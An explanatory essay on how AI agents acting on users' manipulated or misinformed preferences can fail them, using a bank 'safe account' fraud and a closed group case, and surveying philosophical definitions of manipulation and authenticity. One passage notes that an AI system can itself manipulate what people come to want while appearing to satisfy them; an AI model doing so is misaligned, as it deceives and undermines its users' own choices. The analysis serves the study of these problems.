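# Manipulated and misinformed preferences, and why an AI that acts on them fails the person

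## How an AI can follow a person's preferences and still fail the person

People increasingly ask AI systems to act for them. The natural aim for such a system is to do what its user wants, but this can harm the user when the preference is manipulated or misinformed. Sometimes a person wants something only because another party has lied to them, pressured them, or worked for months to change what they care about. An AI that acts on the request without questioning it then serves the other party's purpose at the user's expense. A user who is simply mistaken can be harmed in the same way, even if no one deceived them. The problem belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, but much of the thinking on it comes from older arguments in philosophy and economics about what a preference is and when other people should defer to one.

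This is now a practical problem because AI systems have begun to act on their users' accounts. In December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, Dots, previously limited to a $100 plan, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Forlini reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on what access the user gives them. Barrett and Olinger (2026), in *AI agents could make banking easier, but experts warn of new risks*, reported calls for safeguards, limits and oversight as agents gain the power to move money. If a user has been misled, a chatbot that indulges them gives a bad answer, but an agent can also act on the mistake.

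### Preferences and the beliefs beneath them

A preference is a person's ranking of one option or outcome above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats this ranking as subjective, so "she prefers tea to coffee" is a claim about her, and tea need not be better in any other sense.

Other people can't see how a person ranks her options, so they infer it from what she says and does. Economists call a preference inferred from behaviour a revealed preference. The simplest rule is that if she picks X when she could have had Y, she ranks X at least as high as Y. Her words, choices and ratings make up her apparent preference, which is what she seems to want before anyone asks how she came to want it. These signs can conflict. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should deliberately not pass some human preferences on to AI, gives an example in which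 people say they want an AI that gets facts right but, when they rate answers, favour whichever feels right given what they already believe.

Choices also don't show the beliefs behind them. People want some things for their own sake, such as a child's happiness or freedom from pain, but much of what they want from day to day is a means to something else. Someone buys fluoride toothpaste because they want healthy teeth and believe that fluoride prevents cavities. If they stop believing this, they no longer want the toothpaste, though they still want healthy teeth. Such a preference depends on both an end and a belief about how to achieve it, so an outsider can manipulate the person by changing either.

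The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the role of belief a compact form in 1977. In Jeffrey's model, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, the value of an option X to a person is a weighted average:

U(X) = Σ P(w | X) · u(w)

Here w ranges over the ways the world might be if X is true, P(w | X) is how likely the person thinks each one is, and u(w) is how much the person would value it. New information changes P but not u, so a person's ranking of options can reverse completely even though they still care about the same things. A change in u, by contrast, is a change in the person's values.

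Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not its source intends to deceive. It affects a person's beliefs, P, while manipulation can affect either P or the person's utilities, u. Manipulation can be provisionally defined as influence that works by trickery, pressure or exploited weakness, and that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys several rival definitions, none of which has won general agreement. Manipulation and misinformation overlap, but either can occur without the other. A friend who passes on an out-of-date rumour in good faith misinforms without manipulating, and someone can guilt-trip a person without saying anything false.

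A person's underlying preference is what they want once the effects of false beliefs and manipulation are set aside. A distortion is a gap between their apparent preference and their underlying one. People disagree about whether there is always an underlying preference to find.

### Preference matching

Many AI researchers have equated alignment with satisfying people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise this view, which they call preference matching, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Under preference matching, an AI system is aligned with a single person when it acts to satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible. They find the same idea in standard training practice, where developers collect people's judgments of a system's outputs, fit a reward function (a rule that assigns each output a number) to those judgments, and train the system to score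 well.

The view is attractive partly because it doesn't require anyone at an AI company to decide what a good life is. Even critics like Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that learning a reward function is reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can readily trade cost against quality or time against comfort. Moving money between accounts looks like another such task.

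### The bank call

A woman has £20,000 in savings and an AI assistant that can make payments for her. A caller posing as her bank tells her that criminals have got into her account and that she must move the money to a new, safe one. The call leaves her 95% sure that thieves will take the money unless she moves it, and 98% sure that the new account is safe. She tells the assistant to make the transfer.

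The case is invented, but this type of fraud is common. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) counts 6,016 British cases in 2025 where criminals posed as police or bank staff, with losses of £55.5 million. That was down from 29,406 cases and £137.3 million in 2021. In many of these cases, the criminal asked for a transfer to a "safe account".

Suppose that all she cares about here is how much of her money she keeps, and that the true risk of theft from her existing account is one in a thousand. The caller controls the new account, so whatever she sends there is gone. Each option is then worth the following, on average:

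| | Leave the money | Move the money |
|---|---|---|
| By her beliefs | 5% of £20,000 = £1,000 | 98% of £20,000 = £19,600 |
| In fact | 99.9% of £20,000 = £19,980 | £0 |

Given what she believes, she would be foolish not to move the money. Her reasoning and her wants are both fine. But an assistant that obeys her loses her almost everything she was trying to protect, so it fails her by her own measure, which is how many pounds she keeps. This judgment doesn't require a theory of what is good for her, or the view that she ought to care more about money than she does.

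The zero in the table assumes she gets no refund, which is worse than the usual outcome in Britain. Victims of this kind of fraud got back 80% of the total losses in 2025, according to UK Finance. If she could expect the same share, moving the money would be worth £16,000, still £3,980 less than doing nothing.

The caller needed both lies, because moving the money looks better to her only if she trusts the new account more than the old one. If she had trusted the new account but known the true risk to the old one, she would have expected £19,600 from moving the money and £19,980 from leaving it. If she had feared for the old account but known who owned the new one, she would have expected nothing from moving the money and £1,000 from leaving it. She would have left it in both cases, so correcting either belief is enough to reverse the request.

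Asking her to confirm the transfer is not enough. Meta's agent Muse already asks permission before it sends an email or buys something, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*. In an announcement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026), OpenAI promises that its agent will ask less often for permission the user has already given, but will still check before important actions. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI's Dots AI Agents Were A $100 Feature* describes how users who buy something through ChatGPT's wallet review the total and approve it with a face or fingerprint scan. These checks catch an agent that has misread its instructions, or a stranger holding the phone, but the woman would see exactly the transfer she had asked for and approve it.

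A defender of preference matching can reasonably reply that the woman wants to move the money only as a means of keeping it, so an AI that matched her preference about outcomes would not make the transfer. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes a target of this kind, called informed preferences, where the AI does what the person would want if they were rational and knew the relevant facts. The bank call therefore shows that an AI should not simply obey requests, but it does not refute this more careful form of preference matching.

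### The group

A man joins a closed group. Within a year its members are nearly the only people he talks to. They praise him when he gives and turn cold when he goes home for a weekend. Then he asks his AI assistant to transfer his savings to the group and draft a letter telling his family he is leaving them.

Suppose he has his facts right. He knows the money will not come back, who will spend it, and what the letter will do to his children. An assistant could check every belief behind his request and find nothing to correct, and he would still want to send the money and the letter.

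In Jeffrey's terms, the bank caller changed the woman's probabilities, P, and both rows of the table could use the same utilities, u. The group has changed the man's u. A year ago he ranked life with his family above anything the group had to offer, and now he ranks them the other way round. Carrying out his request is a catastrophe by the old ranking, and blocking it is a catastrophe by the new one. An AI that uses the new ranking is judging by a standard the group created, while one that uses the old ranking is assuming he had no right to change. It could judge the bank call by the woman's own utilities, but it is unclear which ranking counts as the man's own.

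Appealing to informed preferences does not solve the man's case either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution when people's wants shift because they have learned something, but point out that when values themselves change, the later preferences are in no sense better informed than the earlier ones. Values often change without anyone doing wrong. People take up an art to learn to appreciate it, or adopt a new way of life. A novice entering a monastery might also give up savings and family ties, and a log of that novice's messages could look much like the man's.

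The man's case differs from the woman's only if his values changed, and not just his beliefs. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that apparent changes of taste, such as those from addiction, fashion and marketing, are compatible with stable preferences and require only changes in information such as prices and incomes. If that were true of every such change, the man would only have received new information. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, models in which only beliefs change work under fairly tight restrictions, and it would be strange to claim that an adult who has lost interest in childhood games has merely revised some beliefs about them. That seems right, but it shows only that values can change, not how often an apparent change of values is really a false belief.

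The two requests need different handling. If the woman learns who controls the new account, she will very likely withdraw the request herself. No such fact would settle the man's case. Anyone who claims that his request is not really his own must explain how he came to make it, and why that history counts against it when a monk's does not. Actual cases are often mixed, since closed groups also tell lies and fraudsters also frighten people, so a single request may need both kinds of handling.

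### Gabriel's objections, and a further one

Critics objected to preference matching on other grounds well before agents could spend money. Gabriel considers six things an AI might align with: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Gabriel grants that revealed preferences have advantages, since a system can observe behaviour, respond to it in real time, and draw on a large body of work in welfare economics. But Gabriel raises three objections to treating them as authoritative.

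People sometimes prefer things that harm them because they don't know what a choice will lead to, have an addiction, discount the future very steeply, or want to hurt themselves. They also have preferences about how others should behave, for example about their neighbours' sex lives, and some preferences are malicious. An AI that automatically satisfied these preferences would restrict or injure other people. People adapt to deprivation, too. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that someone with a life of misfortune and little hope may be more easily reconciled to having little. A system that learns from that person's choices will infer that they want little.

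Manipulation by other people is not among the three. It overlaps with the objection from harm, since the woman on the phone does not know what her choice will lead to. But if we treat her case as ignorance alone, we overlook the caller, whose involvement changes what an AI should do. An uninformed person makes all kinds of mistakes, many of which do little harm, whereas a manipulator steers her toward one that makes the manipulator money. If assistants reliably do as they are told, the caller can plan the fraud around that and get the money faster than if the woman typed everything herself. The caller can also stay on the line and supply answers to whatever the assistant asks. Worst of all, her certainty and insistence would normally be signs that the request is serious and reasons to go ahead, but here the caller set out to produce them, so the assistant can't rely on them.

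The man's case fits the three objections even less well. Adaptation to deprivation comes closest, but poverty can lower a person's hopes without anyone intending it, whereas people manipulated this man until he stopped wanting other options that were still open to him.

An AI system can itself shape what a person wants. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a standard of satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects human agency from one that wins compliance by influencing what people come to want. The standard also fails to detect manipulation by outsiders. If an assistant is scored on how many requests it fulfils, the transfer to the fraudster and the transfer to the group both count as successes.

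### The case for taking people at their word

There is still a strong case for deferring to people by default. They usually know their own aims, obligations and history far better than any observer does. An assistant has some messages, a calendar and perhaps a list of payments, but no access to most of what went on in a thirty-year marriage. Requests that look alarming from outside often have ordinary explanations. For example, a woman who needs to move £20,000 within the hour may be about to lose a house. A system that resisted every such request would probably be wrong far more often than right, and its users would be worse off.

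It is also unclear what an AI would follow in place of a person's stated wishes. Philosophers discuss the preferences someone would have if they deliberated thoroughly and calmly, with full information and no reasoning errors. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there seems to be no easy way to work these out from the person's actual preferences and circumstances. Someone has to guess, and will be tempted to substitute their own opinions.

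Acting on that temptation could lead to abuse. Berlin (1969) warned in *Two Concepts of Liberty* that those who claim to speak for a person's "real" self can use the claim to override what the person actually wants. An AI company would hold that power over millions of users at once, and manipulators could exploit it too. Suppose the man had joined an ordinary church, and a relative who wanted his savings told the assistant he had been brainwashed. An assistant willing to overrule its user on suspicion of manipulation would give the relative control of the money.

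These arguments are much stronger in the man's case than in the woman's. The woman is the authority on what she wants her savings for, but she has no special knowledge of who is on the phone, which is the only thing anyone needs to doubt. She can easily check by hanging up and calling the number on the back of her card. The dispute with the man is over what he wants, where his authority is normally greatest, and a phone call wouldn't resolve it. Refusing him because the group manipulated him would require an account of manipulation that distinguishes what its members did from what friends, preachers and families do every day.

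## Telling manipulation from legitimate influence

The group praised the man when he gave and turned cold when he went home. Parents, friends and preachers sometimes do the same, so anyone who calls the group manipulative has to say what makes its conduct different. Philosophers disagree about what the difference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation is the fullest guide to the dispute. Robert Noggle, who wrote it, has defended two of the competing definitions himself.

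Most of this work concerns everyday influence. In writing on free will, "manipulation" usually means something more drastic, such as reprogramming most of a person's mind by neurosurgery or brainwashing. The man's case falls somewhere between the two, because a year in the group changed a great deal about him, but its members used tactics that everyone has encountered.

Six tactics make a useful test for the definitions:

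- A lie: the caller tells the woman that the call is from her bank.
- False urgency: the caller tells her that thieves will empty the account within minutes, so that she won't stop to think.
- A guilt trip: Mike thinks his daughter Janice should save her money instead of going on holiday to Brazil. He tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels. The example comes from Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*.
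- Nagging: a teenager asks for a new phone every day until a parent gives in.
- Flattery: the group's members tell the man he is unusually wise and generous. They don't believe it, but praise makes him give.
- A graphic health warning: a government makes cigarette packets carry frightening but accurate pictures of disease.

A definition that matches ordinary speech should probably cover everything here except the warning.

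### Bypassing reason

None of the six tactics fits the common idea that a manipulator bypasses the target's reason and gets them to act without weighing anything. The woman on the phone thinks hard about what to do, and so does Janice. The idea does fit subliminal advertising as people usually imagine it, where a message too brief to notice makes someone want a Coke, but according to the Stanford entry, such methods almost certainly work much less well than their reputation suggests.

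Defenders can loosen the definition so that manipulation is any influence by non-rational means. Barnhill discusses a version from Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, in which the manipulator changes some mental process other than understanding. This covers guilt trips and nagging, but also much innocent behaviour, such as flirting while asking someone on a date. It also covers the health warning, at least for smokers who already know the facts. It arguably doesn't cover the lie, because someone who believes a lie can still reason well from it, as the woman does.

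Another option is to treat emotion as part of reason. On this view, fear of a real disease is a rational response to the picture, so the warning doesn't count as manipulation. But defenders must then say which emotional appeals are legitimate, which is close to the question they set out to answer.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator deliberately and covertly steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how they decide. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them.

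The definition fits online targeting well. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report, based on internal documents, that Facebook could tell when teenagers felt insecure or useless. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements at them. A company that did so could reach a teenager at a weak moment, and the teenager would never learn why the advertisement appeared then. The definition also helps in judging nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that steer people toward one option. A nutrition label influences people openly and helps them think. Putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, because it is meant to work outside people's awareness, though Susser and colleagues allow that it may be justified.

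Barnhill objects that people often know what a manipulator is doing to them. Janice may see that her father is trying to make her feel guilty, feel guilty anyway, and cancel. Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator is usually trying and failing to hide the strategy, and that once the target notices it, she can take it into account like any other influence. That may be true of some guilt trips, but it isn't plausible for nagging, which nobody could hide and which works because it doesn't stop. Other philosophers say that the manipulator hides an intention even if the influence is obvious, but a teenager who nags for a phone has no hidden intention either.

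Hidden influence is still the hardest kind for an assistant to learn about from its user. If the assistant asked the woman on the phone whether anyone was manipulating her, she would honestly say no.

### Trickery

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) starts with a swindler much like the bank caller. The swindler poses as a police officer and asks the victim to withdraw her savings to help catch a dishonest bank teller. Noggle compares the target's beliefs, desires and emotions to three levers that a manipulator operates. Each lever has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant to the decision, desires should follow what the person thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions should fit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. On Noggle's account, a person acts manipulatively when they try to move a lever away from the setting they think is ideal for the target.

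This covers much more than lying. In *Othello*, Iago leads Othello to see a misplaced handkerchief as evidence of his wife's infidelity. Someone who reminds an anxious partner about layoffs at work to win an argument about whose family to visit over the holidays doesn't have to say anything false. False urgency works partly in the same way. Fear keeps the woman's attention on the deadline, so she doesn't consider who is calling.

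The definition also explains why the same technique can be manipulative in one setting and fine in another. Barnhill compares Mike's guilt-tripping Janice about the holiday with a case in which she has embezzled money and he tells her all weekend that she should return it. Janice feels guilty both times, but Mike thinks her guilt about the money is deserved and her guilt about the holiday is excessive. By the same reasoning, a government that shows smokers a diseased lung isn't manipulating them if it believes their fear will be proportionate to the danger.

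Claudia Mills defends a narrower definition, in which manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones. Barnhill's counterexample is a seller who bakes cookies before showing a house. The smell makes buyers keener, but nobody has offered them a reason. Barnhill therefore prefers Noggle's definition, with changes. One change excludes plain lying, which Barnhill sees as a distinct kind of behaviour with its own name. Barnhill concedes that this exclusion may look ad hoc. Another change requires the target to fall short in a way that typically goes against her self-interest, or probably does in the circumstances. On this view, a manipulator makes someone give in to a weakness, as a flatterer does with vanity.

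Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives counterexamples in which the target's mind works as it should. A politician who doesn't care about the environment wins votes with good arguments for protecting it. A husband tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats the food he has cooked. The voters have good reasons for what they believe, and the wife has good reason to be alarmed, yet Klenk counts both cases as manipulation. Defenders of the definition could add a rule that people should influence each other honestly, but the manipulator would be the one breaking that rule, and the definition was supposed to be about faults that the manipulator produces in the target.

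### Pressure

The husband's threat is easier to explain as pressure. In a 1986 book on informed consent, Faden, Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear to a patient that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient isn't convinced, but takes the drug to have a better relationship with the doctor. Rational persuasion would put no pressure on the patient, and coercion would put on so much that no reasonable person would resist. A manipulator makes refusal unpleasant, but a reasonable person might still refuse. Nagging and the group's coldness when the man goes home both fit this description well.

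The view that manipulation is pressure doesn't cover lying, since a lie need not make refusal any harder, and most defenders of the view claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. Even that claim is open to challenge. Barnhill imagines two strangers grabbing the same cheap coat at a sale. One glares and tells the other to let go or be sorry, and the other lets go, though without really expecting violence. Barnhill calls this intimidation, not manipulation, because it simply overpowers the will.

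Joel Rudinow had already proposed a narrower definition in 1978. He held that manipulators either deceive people or play on a supposed weakness, and that pressure counts as manipulation only if it targets a weakness that will leave the person unable to resist. Either-or definitions like this cover most of the tactics, but they don't explain what lying and sulking have in common.

### What the tactics might share

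More recent definitions try to identify the common element. Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. In Massimo Renzo's more exact version, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. This fits the bank call well. The caller leaves the woman able to reason, because the fraud depends on her working out that she should move the money.

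The Stanford entry points out that "reasons" can mean several things. A parent who buys a phone to end the nagging has responded to a real reason, since peace has some value. Renzo could answer that it is the wrong reason for buying a phone. The ambiguity is more serious for the man in the group, who is responding well to his reasons if we judge by his new values, but not if we judge by his old ones. To apply Renzo's definition, an observer must first decide which values supply the reasons, and that is what is in dispute.

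In a 2025 book, Noggle defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. A trick makes the target adopt a faulty belief or another faulty mental state. Pressure leads to akrasia, acting against one's own judgment about what is best. The parent still thinks the phone is a bad idea but gives in anyway. Pressure probably doesn't always work this way. The patient who takes the drug to stay on good terms with the doctor may have made a sensible trade. Noggle could reply that the doctor in that case only made refusing less attractive, but many people would call that manipulation.

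Klenk instead defines manipulation by the manipulator's carelessness. A manipulator picks a method because it works, without caring whether it shows the target any reasons. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, compares this to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, where the speaker, unlike a liar, doesn't care whether a statement is true. The definition covers the insincere politician, the threatening husband, and a cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where pupils will take more of it.

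This definition may be too broad, because someone who dresses up for an interview also chooses clothes for their effect. Klenk could say, as Susser and colleagues do about the cafeteria, that manipulation is sometimes justified. But the broader the definition, the less an assistant learns from finding that something meets it.

### Doing without a definition

Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that no definition of manipulation will work. Barnhill lists sixteen features that Ackerman connects with manipulation, including shrewdness, ulterior motives, leaving out information and making it awkward to say no. In Ackerman's view, various combinations of these features amount to manipulation, but no single feature is necessary or sufficient. Barnhill finds this view tempting.

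Shlomo Cohen developed the idea in a 2025 book, arguing that to see an influence as manipulation is to see it as operating a person like a machine. How well the comparison fits depends on factors such as how far the influencer exploits weaknesses, conceals the method, and produces effects the target doesn't want, so there is no sharp boundary. Cohen also counts harmless social acts as manipulation, such as calming someone's insecurities to make a conversation easier, and concludes that manipulation isn't typically bad. The Stanford entry replies that people usually call something manipulation partly to condemn it, so a definition that drops the condemnation misses much of what they mean.

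In *Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein doubts that any single definition covers all manipulation, and uses more than one. The first chapter, *Defining Manipulation* (2025), describes manipulation as influence that fails to respect the victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. This definition is deliberately loose, and Sunstein claims only that it captures many cases.

### Where the definitions agree

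The table below applies the definitions to the six tactics. Most of its verdicts are inferences from the definitions, not the philosophers' published views. Ackerman and Cohen have no row because their view gives degrees of resemblance instead of a yes or no.

| Manipulation is... | Lie | False urgency | Guilt trip | Nagging | Flattery | Health warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing deliberation entirely | No | No | No | No | No | No |
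| Any non-rational influence | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Only if hidden | No | Yes | No |
| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | No |
| Pressure short of coercion (Faden, Beauchamp and King) | No | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Interference with reasons (Gorin, Renzo) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends which reasons count | Yes | No |
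| Inducing a mistake (Noggle, 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the parent acts against their own judgment | Yes | No |
| Carelessness about reasons (Klenk) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends why the government chose it |

Six of the eight definitions clearly cover false urgency, flattery and, if hidden influence is set aside, the guilt trip. Only one clearly covers the health warning, and it also counts flirting as manipulation. The lie fits the definitions slightly less well than flattery does, but this only affects what we call it, since nobody thinks the caller's lie is a legitimate way to get the money. The definitions differ most on nagging.

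The bank call consists of a lie and false urgency, so an assistant can treat it as manipulation without choosing a definition. The group is harder to classify. Its flattery counts as manipulation on most definitions, but partly because its members don't mean what they say. Its coldness resembles nagging, since the man can see it and it works by making one choice unpleasant.

### What makes manipulation wrong

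Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong, all things considered. If an interrogator could find a hidden bomb only by manipulating the terrorist who planted it, most people would want the interrogator to go ahead. The usual view is that manipulation is wrong unless something outweighs or cancels the objection to it, as the rules of poker cancel any objection to bluffing.

Harm alone is nearly enough to explain what is wrong with the bank call, since the woman stands to lose £20,000. But people also object to manipulation that leaves them no worse off, or even benefits them, so many philosophers appeal to autonomy, a person's ability to run her life by her own judgment.

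Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that the wrongness of manipulation has relatively little to do with autonomy. Manipulators leave the target a choice, and usually rely on the target to make it. The caller, for instance, needs the woman to decide to move her money. Buss also denies that an autonomous person would rationally reject all manipulation, because much of it is benign or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love, since courtship often involves manipulation.

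Defenders of autonomy can reply that someone with false beliefs still chooses but is less able to reach the ends she has chosen, which can reasonably be counted as a loss of autonomy. They can also reply that the manipulation people welcome in courtship may not be the wrongful kind. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, takes a position close to Buss's. It argues that someone can be fully autonomous and still be a victim of manipulation, so anyone who thinks that manipulative technology reduces autonomy has to show it empirically.

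The bank call gives Buss some support. The woman's values and reasoning are intact, and saying that she has lost autonomy adds little to saying that a thief is tricking her out of her money. Autonomy looks more important in the group case, but only if there is some way to tell whether the man's new preference is his own.

A different explanation is that manipulators use people. Mills writes that they treat reasons as causal levers, so a bad reason may work as well as a good one. Renzo argues that they take over the target's power to think and act, and use it for their own ends. This fits both cases, since the caller uses the woman's prudence and the group uses the man's wish for approval. It also helps explain why people who find out they were manipulated feel played, as Susser and colleagues describe it. That feeling is harder to explain if manipulation is wrong only because it causes mistakes.

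Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that manipulation involves no special wrong, and that when it is wrong, it is because the manipulator infringes some other right. The caller is trying to take the woman's property by fraud, which is objection enough. The group is a harder case for Gibert. People are generally free to praise a man or to stop talking to him, so Gibert would have to find a right that the members infringed by doing these things to get his savings. The Stanford entry adds that we should already have some independent reason to believe in that right.

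Sunstein proposes a moral right not to be manipulated. This wouldn't solve the problem with Gibert's view, which needs rights that don't already presuppose that manipulation is wrong. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) defends the objections that manipulation insults people's dignity as agents and that it replaces their choices with those of outsiders, who probably know less about their lives. The second objection applies equally to an AI that overrides its users, and the chapter also uses it against paternalistic coercion.

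Sunstein is more cautious about a legal right, which could easily be too vague or too broad. The law should probably begin with the worst practices, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money. Sunstein regards such manipulation as a form of theft. That description fits the bank caller exactly, but it fits the group less well because the man knows what he is giving away and wants to do it.

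### Whether manipulation needs intent

In 1996 Noggle treated manipulation as intentional by definition. On this view, someone who sincerely stirs up a misguided emotion isn't manipulating, just as someone who sincerely says something false isn't lying. One practical argument for this is that people can be expected to obey a rule against manipulation only if they can tell when they are breaking it, and they know their own intentions better than they know what is truly ideal for someone else. Noggle accepts that a racist who sincerely tries to spread racial fear is therefore not a manipulator, but adds that the racist may be doing something worse.

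Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, develops the point with an invented narcissist, Egon, who sincerely believes that other people's ideal state is whatever serves Egon. By Noggle's definition, Egon can lie to people and play on their emotions for his own benefit without manipulating anyone. That is hard to accept. If the group's members honestly believe that the man is wise to give them everything and that his guilt about going home is appropriate, then they aren't manipulating him in Noggle's sense either, even if they treat him exactly as cynical members would.

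Other philosophers think manipulation requires less intent. Marcia Baron thinks a person who is determined to get their way and reckless about how they do it can meet the requirement. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and Manne thinks Joan can be manipulating them without consciously intending to.

Algorithms raise the same problem. A platform might automatically test different notifications and keep those that lead to the most sales. It could easily settle on messages that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers say such a system manipulates only in a looser sense, and others trace the manipulation to designers who didn't take enough care to prevent it.

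An assistant can avoid much of this dispute, because it mainly needs to know what has happened to its user. Klenk's 2022 paper separates acting manipulatively from being manipulated. Klenk argues that if Iago turned out to be a cyborg, whatever was wrong with Othello's beliefs would be just as wrong. Klenk still requires that an injustice played some part, so if a bad dream had made Othello suspect his wife, his behaviour would be tragic but not manipulated.

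The user can lose just as much when the person who persuades her is sincere. Suppose that instead of getting the call, the woman gets a warning about her bank from a worried friend, who believes it and forwards it with the details of the "safe" account. If the warning leaves her as sure as the caller would have, moving the money will look just as sensible to her, and she will lose just as much, because her loss depends on what she believes and who controls the new account. The assistant has the same reason to question the transfer whether a criminal or a friend persuaded her.

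Intent affects what happens when the assistant questions a transfer. The friend will help to put things right after learning that the message was false, while the caller will look for a way around the assistant's questions. If the assistant asks everyone who makes a large transfer whether someone told them to do it, the friend's victim will say yes, but a competent fraudster will have told their victim to say no. A question that catches nearly every honest mistake in testing could therefore fail against fraudsters, and fail more often as they learn about it. Checks that don't rely on the user's answers, such as confirming with the bank who owns the receiving account, should be more reliable.

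But a source can adapt without intending anything. The platform that keeps whichever notifications sell the most will also keep whichever ones get past a filter. Designers need to know whether a source keeps adjusting to their safeguards, and they can sometimes see that from its behaviour without knowing what anyone intends.

### What an outside observer can check

Noggle conceded in 1996 that outsiders can rarely tell whether someone is acting manipulatively. If Smith makes Jones angry, an observer would have to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, and what effect Smith expects to have. An assistant with a few messages has little chance of finding this out. In a 2022 paper, Barnhill suggested a more practical approach, which is to pick out the specific feature of an influence that prompted the complaint and ask whether influence of that sort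 is a problem. An observer can look for several such features without settling the definition:

- The request depends on a claim that is false, or that the person has no way to check except through the source.
- The influence would stop working if the source were open about it. Dowding and Oprea, in *Manipulation in Politics and Public Policy* (2024), propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" for measuring how manipulative an influence is. A simple version is to imagine the source announcing its purpose and methods, and ask whether the person would still go along.
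- The source punishes the person for refusing, or for taking time to decide.
- The source keeps the person away from people who might disagree.
- The source gains from the request.

The bank call has three of these. The caller's claims are false, the fraud would fail if the caller described it honestly, and the caller gets the money. If the caller also insists that she stay on the line and tell no one, that is a fourth. The health warning has hardly any. Its claims are true, smokers can check them elsewhere, and the government could print the warning's purpose on the packet and it would still work.

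The man has his facts right, so an observer will find no false claim behind his request. But there are other signs of manipulation. The group's praise would probably lose its effect if the members admitted they didn't mean it, they turn cold when he visits his family, he talks to almost no one outside the group, and the group gets his savings. A monastery may also receive a novice's savings, but it has little else in common with the group if it explains what it is doing, lets the novice see family, and insists on a long wait before any gift. A monastery that did the opposite should worry an observer as much as the group does.

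None of these features proves manipulation by itself. Shops gain from their customers' choices, and real emergencies have deadlines. The assistant will also know about some features only from someone else's description, which a self-interested relative could make up.

The list should not include how foolish the choice looks. The Stanford entry reports Sarah Skwire's criticism of the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, who called various sales practices manipulative. Skwire suspects they did so because the customers' choices seemed irrational to them, and she sees this as contempt for the decisions of poorer people. An assistant that inferred manipulation from the size of the man's gift would be reasoning the same way, and would also have to suspect that every novice and philanthropist had been manipulated.

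## Judging whether a preference is the person's own

Even if the group manipulated the man, his wish to give it his savings could still be his own. Parents who guilt-trip a child into piano lessons are manipulating the child, but if the child grows up to love playing, we would still call that love the child's own. An assistant that has recognised manipulation therefore still has to judge whether the resulting preference is the person's own.

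Philosophers usually treat whether a preference is the person's own as a question about autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes competence, which includes the ability to reason and control oneself, from authenticity, which means that the desires a person acts on are in some sense her own. The woman on the phone and the man in the group are both competent, so the question is whether their preferences are authentic.

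The entry also makes two points that limit what can count as a good test of authenticity. The first is that autonomy can be local. An addicted smoker may run the rest of her life well but be unable to control her smoking. So the assistant only needs to judge this one wish, not whether the man is an autonomous person. The second is that any plausible standard of basic autonomy has to count most adults as autonomous, partly because their autonomy protects them from paternalism. If a test disqualified most of what ordinary people want, an assistant that used it could overrule nearly anyone.

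### Wanting to want it

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described two addicts who both take the drug they crave. One hates the craving and wishes it didn't move him to act, while the other is happy to be an addict. Frankfurt explained the difference by saying that people have desires about their own desires. On this view, a desire is a person's own if she wants it to move her to act and has no reservations about that. Gerald Dworkin gave a similar account of autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Frankfurt was writing about free will, but philosophers also used his idea as a model of autonomy.

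An assistant could use this test to identify requests the person would disown. A gambler who asks it to block betting sites, then asks at midnight to unblock them, probably doesn't want to want to bet. The man's desire to give money would also fail the test if he gave only because he couldn't bear the members' coldness, and despised himself for it.

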